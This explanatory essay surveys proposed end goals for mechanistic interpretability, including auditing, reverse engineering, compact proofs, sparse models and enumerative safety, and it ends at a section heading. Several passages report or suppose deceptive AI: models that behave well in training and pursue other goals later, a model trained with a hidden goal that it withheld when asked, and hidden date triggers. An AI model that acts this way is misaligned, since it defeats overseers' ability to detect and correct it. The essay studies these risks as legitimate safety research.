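# What success in interpretability research would look like, and which proposed end goals are clearest

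## What an end goal for interpretability has to specify

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current AI. Developers train these networks on data instead of writing their rules, and the learned rules lie in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. The most ambitious branch of the field is mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes its aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

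Much interpretability research is meant to make AI safer. If people could see how a model reaches its outputs, they might catch dangerous behaviour before it did any harm, but how this would work in practice is less settled. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) asked what the research was supposed to lead to in the end, and answered that this was "not clear at all". An end goal should therefore state what interpretability research would finally produce and how people would use it to make AI safer.

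### What researchers look at inside a network

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt. At each layer of the network, the activations form a long list, which can be treated as a point in a space of many dimensions. Each entry in the list usually belongs to one unit of the network, called a neuron.

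In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the sentence from its training data. The output would be the same either way, so the researchers looked at the model's activations. They found one group of features for Dallas, another for Texas, another for the idea of a capital, and others that push the model towards saying "Austin".

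A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. Researchers dispute the exact definition. Bereska and Gavves define features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, though they admit that this notion is elusive. Lindsey and colleagues call their own definition fuzzy. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. In this example, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, which combine with the capital features to promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so both guesses above were partly right.

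There is probably no single neuron for "Texas". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with each other somewhat. This interference is tolerable when each feature is active only rarely. So "Texas" is a pattern across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns.

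Researchers have several tools for finding such patterns. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property from activations. Lindsey and colleagues did not use a probe for Texas, but a researcher could build one by running the model on a few thousand sentences, half of them about places in Texas, recording the activations, and training the classifier to tell the two halves apart. Training a probe takes little compute, but the researcher has to think of the property beforehand. A probe that works also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

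A sparse autoencoder does not need the researcher to name a property first. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it builds up during its own training. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. If $x$ is the list of activations at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

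$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is zero or a positive number that measures how active the feature is, and $F$ is the size of the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million features, but about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and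 colleagues used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It replaces a large part of the network, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the activations at one point.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". In an earlier demonstration, Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's responses focused on the bridge.

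The California swap also tests whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes. Researchers check this either by replacing the network with the explanation or by intervening on the network, as here. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Gabriel Goh, then in OpenAI's interpretability team, suggested in 2019 that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. The Dallas work falls far short of that standard. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The swap is good evidence that a Texas step matters for this one answer, but it doesn't show how the model does geography in general.

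### Why tests of behaviour may not be enough

Asking about fifty other cities could expose a model that had merely memorised "Austin", without anyone looking inside it. More testing like this can find most faults. The worrying exception is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Both a deceptive model and a safe one would pass the tests, so a pass is little evidence of which one the testers have. Testing measures average behaviour on a sample of inputs. To rule out deception, developers need a worst-case claim that covers every input the model could meet, including a real opportunity to do damage, which testers may be unable to stage convincingly.

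Looking inside a model might help because it gives an overseer more to observe. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), the write-up of a workshop exercise, argues that the more information one sees, the harder it is for something bad to look good. It also acknowledges other ways to find hidden abilities. For example, one can train a copy of the model to manipulate people and measure how good it becomes.

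Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal: appeasing the biases of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The model did not readily reveal this goal when asked directly, but interpretability tools found features for appeasing those biases. This is encouraging direct evidence, but it comes from a single model in which researchers deliberately planted the goal, and withholding a goal under direct questioning is a mild form of concealment. In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël noted that the first major audits of deception came from behavioural work, including simple prompting, and judged that auditing for deception was still much simpler without interpretability.

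Finding a suspicious feature is not conclusive either. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into them, since a model can know about lies and be able to lie without lying. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has raised the converse problem. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and an inspector would then find none, whatever the model might do once it had the chance. The case for looking inside models therefore rests less on what inspection has caught so far than on the expectation that later models will hide things better.

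Researchers divide alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want, into two problems, and deception belongs to one of them. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximise customers' ratings. If customers give high marks to flattery, the objective was a bad one and the failure is outer. If the objective was fine but the model learned a different goal that happened to earn the same ratings during training, the failure is inner. Interpretability bears mainly on inner alignment, because studying a model's weights might reveal which goal it has learned but can't reveal which goal the company should have chosen.

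### How the question of end goals arose

In November 2019, Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* how Olah thought interpretability could help. Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team at the time, confirmed in a comment that the account was pretty accurate. The post lists four uses, in Olah's order of importance.

The most important use of interpretability was auditing. Before releasing a model, developers inspect what it has learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard the model and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, a golf term for retaking a bad shot. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The second use was deliberate design, in which engineers who understand why their models work can build better ones and foresee how they will fail. The third was feedback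 on process, in which trainers reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself, at the risk of teaching it to look good to the tools. The last was to use networks as microscopes, extracting knowledge from them without letting them act. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to be competitive.

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments he had heard for why the field would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a 20th was added later. Some are uses in Olah's sense, such as auditing a model for deception. Others are side benefits, such as speeding up every other kind of alignment research, which a small discussion group rated highest on the list. One entry is that a theory may not be needed at all, because it would be odd if understanding these systems did not help. Nanda wrote the post in a few hours and presented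 it as early-stage thinking. It is a useful catalogue of reasons, but hardly any of the entries describes a point at which the work would be finished.

This was the gap that Charbel-Raphaël went for in August 2023. He had taught interpretability to newcomers to AI safety and had come to regret how many he had steered towards it. In his view researchers did not know what they were aiming at and relied too much on lucky discoveries. He went through six candidates for the end of the story:

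- enumerative safety, which means listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones;
- reverse engineering, which turns the network into something people can read, such as annotated code;
- Olah's "interpretability dream", which Charbel-Raphaël took to be enumerative safety again, with circuits in place of features;
- retargeting the search, where developers find the goal inside a model and replace it with a better one;
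- relaxed adversarial training, which trains a model against troubling internal states or descriptions of situations when nobody can construct the full inputs;
- microscope AI, the last of Olah's four uses.

He objected to all of them, although he thought retargeting was promising and called adversarial training on internal states the only end goal he was "kind of excited about". In a later, milder review, he said sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and allowed that a complete list of features might be a possible end goal after all.

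Several researchers rejected the demand to specify an end goal. Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, since nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. He thought a principled understanding of deep learning was worth having for its own sake. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that he did not try hard to work backwards from an end state. He saw interpretability as a bet on giving researchers new capabilities that other alignment techniques could later build on, and he liked practical tasks because they test whether people have understood anything.

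I think Ngo and Shah are right about individual projects. It would be silly to stop someone from studying how a model stores facts because she can't explain how her work would lead to a safe superintelligence. But funders and companies also cite interpretability as part of a plan for making dangerous systems safe, and they need to specify what that plan will deliver.

Anthropic, for example, presents interpretability as a way to check whether a model is aligned with human values. Anyone who proposes this use should explain what the check would involve.

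### Four questions for every proposal

Such an account has to answer four questions.

1. What is the finished product?
2. What do people do with it to make AI safer?
3. What must be true of trained models for that to work?
4. How could anyone tell how near the goal is?

Olah's auditing proposal shows how these requirements apply. The product is a set of tools that reliably find problems in a trained model, and developers use them to decide whether to release the model or start again. This requires that problems leave traces the tools can detect, and that the model is not changing its own internals to fool them. To measure progress, Olah's team had a game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A colleague then has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's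 errors. The game does test the tools, but a planted fault in an image classifier may be far easier to find than a goal that a model acquired by itself.

At the workshop behind *Impact stories for model internals*, the organiser asked similar questions about each use: how much human understanding it requires, how much of the model the explanation has to cover, and whether it needs access to the internals at all. The coverage needed can change within a single proposal. Finding a dangerous capability is valuable even if the audit method is crude, but finding none is weak evidence of safety unless the audit was extremely thorough. Many proposals seem close to success at finding problems but very far from being able to show that there are none.

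### What complete success would leave unsolved

Even if interpretability tools let developers read any model in full, they would still have to choose what to train it for. A fully readable model can still carry out a harmful request from the person who controls it, and a company that finds a fault in its model may release it anyway because a rival is about to release its own.

Charbel-Raphaël made this argument, while granting that nobody had claimed otherwise. Several well-known accounts of AI catastrophe involve no deception, including Paul Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure instead of what people care about. Charbel-Raphaël compared the situation to nuclear weapons, which have nearly caused disaster several times even though physicists completely understand how they work. He concluded that coordination matters more than interpretability, because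 enough coordination would ensure humanity's survival and no amount of interpretability would.

The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that understanding is not sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. Shah remarked that several of Charbel-Raphaël's complaints would apply equally to any technique for building aligned models. Nanda's list also contains a partial reply on coordination. Developers who can inspect each other's systems have more reason to trust each other, regulators can set stricter rules if tools exist to check compliance, and a clear example of a model that seems aligned but is deceptive could persuade sceptics to slow down. Charbel-Raphaël answered that these are indirect ways to improve coordination, and that a public statement on AI risk had already done more for it than interpretability probably ever would. The discussion group that rated Nanda's list seems to have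 had similar doubts, since its off-the-cuff scores put regulation second to last and coordination last.

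## Reverse engineering a model into something people can check

A compiler turns a programmer's source code into machine instructions that almost nobody can read. With skill and patience, engineers who have only the instructions can work backwards to something readable. Olah pictured interpretability as doing the same for neural networks. According to evhub, he thought the recovered code might be as big as the entire Linux kernel, but would be faithful to the model and understandable to people.

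If this worked, it could expose a deceptive model. Such a model needs some way to detect whether anybody is watching, and someone reading the source code could find that part.

Olah believed that networks learn meaningful features and that people could understand all of them with enough work, even if that meant inspecting every neuron. He also expected models to become easier to understand as they improved, up to around human-level ability, because weak models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and represent muddled ones instead. He had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the less powerful AlexNet. Beyond human-level ability, he expected models to use concepts that were still crisp but alien. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan doubted that even human-like concepts would be easy to recover, because neuroscientists struggle to read people's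 concepts off the wiring and chemistry of the brain, even though people understand each other's concepts easily.

### What "faithful" should mean

In the comments on evhub's post, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code would give identical outputs or only capture everything important. He didn't see how the outputs could be identical, since networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete. He also wondered whether anyone had tried the idea on a toy network of about a hundred neurons.

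Goh replied that exact identity was nearly impossible because of the quirks of computer arithmetic. His team wanted "effectively identical" behaviour, so he asked only that the readable version match the original's accuracy. This standard permits rounding weights and deleting ones that make no difference, but rules out approximations that are merely easier to read. On discreteness, he noted that people also write and understand numerical algorithms, such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for picking out distinctive points in images. His team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

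Goh's test is demanding, but it could miss the cases that matter most for safety because it measures average accuracy over a test set. Suppose a model behaves normally until it sees a certain date, and the readable version leaves out the check for that date. If the date never comes up in the test set, both versions get the same score.

Two systems can also produce the same outputs in different ways. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit the researchers knew. Cross-layer transcoders, the kind of tool Lindsey and colleagues used on the Dallas prompt, could rewrite a long chain of steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The explanation matched the model's behaviour but got the mechanism wrong. Someone who relied on it to edit the model, or to predict its behaviour in a new situation, could be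 badly misled. Goh's replacement test therefore needs to be combined with interventions on the original network, such as the swap of Texas for California.

### What the finished product would be

Charbel-Raphaël complained that "reverse engineering" could mean several different products, and that he could not see a successful way forward with any of them.

One possible product of reverse engineering a model is annotated source code. Engineers could search it for dangerous routines, remove them, and perhaps prove that the rest is safe. Charbel-Raphaël thought that modular code with GPT-4's abilities would be dangerous, because people could optimise it in many ways and might set it to improve itself. He was especially worried about having an automated process write it.

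Translating a network into readable code would not add any abilities at first. The danger is that people could then improve the code deliberately, though so far they have found it hard to improve networks this way. Olah described how his team found the neurons in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature and concluded that adding more neurons there might help. Meanwhile, other researchers added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Charbel-Raphaël later decided that he had generally been wrong to think useful interpretability would be too dangerous to publish. But he was judging partial tools such as sparse autoencoders, and complete source code for a leading model would help a competitor far more. His original worry is a good reason to guard such code as closely as companies guard their weights, but not much of a reason to avoid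 producing it, since the equally capable network exists anyway.

Reverse engineering could also produce a plain-language account of the model's behaviour. An overseer could read why the model made a decision and judge whether the reasons were acceptable. Charbel-Raphaël asked whether such an account would explain each token, each sentence or each paragraph. That seems answerable, since engineers routinely describe one program at several levels of detail. Knowing whether the account is true is harder, because someone has to check it against the network's computations, which requires a more exact description of them.

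A map of functions would show which abilities a model has and where in the model they are located. Developers could use it to discover that a model can hack, even if the model has hidden that ability. Charbel-Raphaël replied that this amounts to ordinary capability testing, because researchers almost always start with prompts that bring the ability out. That is a fair objection to maps made this way, but a map that revealed abilities no prompt had triggered would be more useful than testing. He did not expect such a map any time soon.

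The last product is a circuit graph, which shows the parts of a model that produce a behaviour and how they affect each other. With a good graph, people could predict where the model will fail and change the part responsible. Charbel-Raphaël found existing graphs overwhelming and very limited in what they explain, giving the example of a graph of how one small model completes one kind of sentence.

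### One circuit, step by step

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

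A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found that the model does something similar using its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of these heads.

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record its position. They are called duplicate token heads. Two other kinds of head, working as a pair, arrive at the same information by another route.
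2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record. Their output steers the next group of heads away from John.
3. That group, the name mover heads, looks back over the names, attends mostly to Mary, and copies her name to the output.

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on one sentence but replaced a single head's contribution with what it had computed for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the head carried information about which name was repeated, the replacement would make the model's answer worse. They then checked each head's role separately. For example, the name mover heads put the name they were reading among their top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

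The finished circuit has 26 heads. To score it, Wang and colleagues compared the numerical scores that the model gives to the two names. Let $F(M)$ be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one in the full model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the same lead when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head is fixed at its average activation. They found

$$F(M) = 3.56, \qquad |F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46,$$

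so the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's performance.

Then they disabled all the name mover heads at once, and to their surprise the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do different things, had compensated. Wang and colleagues called them backup name movers. A circuit can therefore score well while leaving out parts that the model would use if something broke, so they added a completeness test. For every set of heads $K$ inside the circuit, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike, so that $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ stays small. The circuit passed when they chose $K$ at random, but when they searched for the worst $K$, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

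The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately. The model can do the task without any single MLP except the first, but it fails if all the later ones are removed together. The circuit explains why GPT-2 predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but as Charbel-Raphaël pointed out, it doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts a person's name at all.

Even so, the explanation predicted a mistake. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, repeating Mary's name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4% of the time. They admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing about the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example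 in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

### From explanations to proofs

The most exact form of reverse engineering would let people prove how a model behaves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny versions of the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. They trained each one, with a single attention head and no MLPs, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

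The goal was to prove a statement of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[f(x, \mathcal{M}(x))] \ge b,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $f$ scores each answer, and $b$ is the guaranteed average score. Here $f$ was accuracy and every input was equally likely. The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, roughly 17 million, and counts the right answers. It gives a perfect bound and requires no understanding, but the number of inputs explodes as the model reads longer sequences.

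Knowing how the models work allows a shorter proof. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues also proved that if such a model is right on certain simple sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it must be right on more complicated ones. To check 5, 9, 2, 7, for instance, they only need to check sequences that end in 7 and contain 9 and at most one of 5 and 2. They called this proof "cubic" because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. Sub-cubic proofs save more work by using the rest of the explanation. In all, Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies.

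| Proof | Computation needed (arithmetic operations) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one technique for tightening the bound | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input and gives up less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The sub-cubic proofs lose much more because they have to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The bound can therefore be used to grade explanations. Some proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. Even at equal length, these proofs gave better bounds for models in which that assumption was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations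 and cites two follow-up papers, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

Small errors were the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues could approximate each of the matrices behind the attention pattern quite well. But when they assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Such errors mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to show why they must. The researchers suspect that often no short reason exists, which would be a serious problem for models with dozens of layers. They suggest settling for heuristic arguments about the typical case, but these would not give developers the certainty of a proof.

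Even a successful proof of this kind only guarantees average accuracy, and with a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on nearly one input in twenty. To rule out deception, developers would need a bound close to 100% on a realistic range of inputs and a formula for $f$ that recognises deception. That formula would be much harder to write than one that checks whether a model picked the largest of four numbers.

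### Models that are easier to take apart

Researchers can also make the job easier by changing how they train the model. Nearly all the weights in an ordinary "dense" model are nonzero, so each neuron interacts with a huge number of others. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations.

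The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models equally good at predicting code. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

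In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two numbers. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines which mark the model prints. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

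Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to miss the nesting. The full model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake. This is stronger evidence than a clear circuit diagram, because the explanation predicted an error in models that nobody had reverse engineered.

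Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they examined by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits do not match the models' actual computations. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that fixing the parts of the model outside the circuit at their averages is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that swaps activations between inputs whenever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

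A circuit for one task also explains little about what the same weights do on other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain weights one at a time. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed its checks, a far larger fraction than in dense models. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated pipeline that uses language models to explain individual weights across the whole training distribution.

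Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and nobody has yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the best models. Leo Gao, the lead researcher, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that he considers having to train special models a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

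To apply the method to an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations from one to the other. They changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single, then translated that change into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models.

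Dense models may also be easier to interpret than researchers who train sparse models assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons work as well as sparse autoencoder features for describing a model's computations in terms of a few active parts, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. If this holds in large models, researchers may not need to train sparse ones.

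These circuits all carry out tasks much simpler than the behaviour that worries people. When leogao (2025) announced the sparse models on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He stressed in the LessWrong comments that this was his own opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

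His first argument is that reverse engineering would help distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as whether a model is aligned or scheming. He compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields a little information with each experiment and can leave a confusing or wrong overall picture. A proper debugger shows the programmer several mistaken assumptions at once. He also argues that understanding will stay useful even though future systems will probably look very different from current ones, because people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

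Gao thinks the field can measure its progress well. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker ones and try to work up to the stronger ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which needed more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, and ignored the MLPs. Gao's team explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is awkward, since his team trained new models to be readable and GPT-2 was not. He also concedes that randomly chosen parts of his team's sparse models are much harder to interpret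 than the parts in the circuits, and Ryan Greenblatt's standard for success would require researchers to explain random parts.

Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could then learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He admits that fully understanding networks might not be possible. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had given up on full reverse engineering by the time he spoke to Rob Wiblin in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) rejects the whole approach as resting on a flawed assumption.

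One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is unattainable in principle, because AI systems absorb much of the detail of the world and no human mind can hold all of it. Even if a person only had to be able to answer any particular question given enough time, being certain of the answer would still require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter had once hoped that good but inconclusive arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of behaviour like that of the backup name movers, which become active only when other parts fail. The commenter added that people who settle for such arguments are no longer doing something very different from the pragmatic research that Gao contrasts with his own.

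The objection is convincing when the goal is a complete account of a frontier model. Gao and colleagues partly avoid it by proposing to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as examples of deception. They would use what they learn in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. This could reveal how a model deceives in those examples, but it would not show that the model never deceives in other ways, because someone has to choose the examples in advance.

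## Olah's plan to base safety claims on a complete list of features

Olah's plan is to list every feature in a model, an approach Nanda calls enumerative safety. If researchers could do this, they might be able to make claims about everything the model could do, even in situations nobody has imagined. They would not have to choose examples of deception in advance.

Olah describes the plan in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note from May 2023. Most of the note is about what researchers could build once they had solved superposition, and only a few paragraphs near the end cover the plan. He calls the plan a "north star" for his team's research. For more detail, he refers readers to a 2022 paper on toy models of superposition that he wrote with colleagues at Anthropic.

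### Why start with the smallest parts

Olah admits that it is strange for his team to start with single features and circuits when people want to know whether a model lies. He argues that researchers who start with the big question easily fool themselves. Suppose a researcher expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector and trains a probe to find it. The probe may succeed in a layer that only has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because these together predict a dog's head very well. The researcher would conclude that this layer detects dog heads, but the model doesn't combine the parts until the next layer.

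Claims about a small circuit are harder to get wrong because, if the circuit is small enough, they are mathematical statements that anyone can check against the weights. Such claims cover very little of what people want to know, but Olah hopes that with enough effort researchers could break any claim about a whole model down into claims about circuits. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms and programmers rarely read machine instructions, but both can go back to them to settle a dispute. Olah wants circuits to be the same kind of foundation for interpretability.

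### A claim about every situation

The safety claims Olah has in mind are ones like "a model will never lie". In a talk published in February 2023, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he described their general form: for all the situations a model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. In symbols,

$$\forall s \in S:\ \neg D_X(M, s),$$

where $S$ is the set of all situations that the model $M$ could meet, and $D_X(M, s)$ means that $M$ deliberately does X in situation $s$. This is a worst-case claim, so a single situation in which the model deliberately deceives someone would make it false.

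Nobody could establish this by testing. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts that are only ten tokens long. A complete list of features might offer a way round the problem:

1. An input can affect what a model does only through the model's activations.
2. If the list is complete, every set of activations is some combination of features on the list. The number of combinations is astronomical, but the list itself is finite.
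3. The weights connecting the features are the same for every input. Researchers can follow them from any feature to see what it could influence, without running a particular prompt.
4. Suppose researchers find every feature related to deception and show that none of them feeds into the circuits that choose what the model tells its user. Then no input could make the model deceive its user by that route, because an input can only activate features that the researchers have already checked.

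This would also help with dangers nobody has thought of, since the features behind them would be on the list too. But the argument fails if the list leaves anything out. It also requires the features to account for everything the model computes, and each feature to mean the same thing wherever it is active.

### How superposition hides the list

In a network without superposition, making the list would be easy because each feature would have its own neuron, and researchers could go through the neurons one at a time. With superposition, they would have to search infinitely many directions without knowing which ones are features or how many features there are. Superposition also prevents them from finding one feature, subtracting its direction and searching what is left, because features overlap and subtracting one damages others.

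Rare features are the most likely to be in superposition. For the 2022 paper, Olah and his colleagues trained small networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. Each neuron worked on a single number when the numbers were nearly always nonzero, but on many when each number was nonzero only one time in a thousand.

Language models have many rare features. Olah points out that many models can identify him, although his name might appear only once in a hundred million tokens. A feature for a secret instruction, or for the date when a model should change its behaviour, could be just as rare. He worries that a rarely active direction could make the model behave totally differently.

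Superposition also causes interference, which matters more for worst-case claims than for average ones. If a feature overlaps by 0.01 with each of 200 others, activating one of them has almost no effect on it. But an input that activates all 200 at full strength contributes $200 \times 0.01 = 2$, twice the feature's own full activation. An attacker could search for such an input. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Even with a perfect list of features, researchers would have to account for features accidentally activating each other.

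The 2022 paper proposes three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. Penalising activations during training easily removes superposition from toy models, but would probably make a large language model perform much worse. Most researchers have therefore looked for features after training, using sparse autoencoders, which so far recover only part of what a model computes.

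Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, formerly of OpenAI, argued in 2026 that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. His preliminary estimates, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, are that about 90% of the units he considered in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about another 7% have two. If he is right, the model's neurons may already provide most of the list of features. Some people at OpenAI called this a major moment in the history of science, but several interpretability researchers were much less excited. Mowshowitz thinks the work is useful but doesn't show that interpretability will soon be solved. The minor functions and the remaining few per cent of units matter a great deal for Olah's plan, because a dangerous behaviour hidden in any of them would make the worst-case claim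 false.

### Checking a million features

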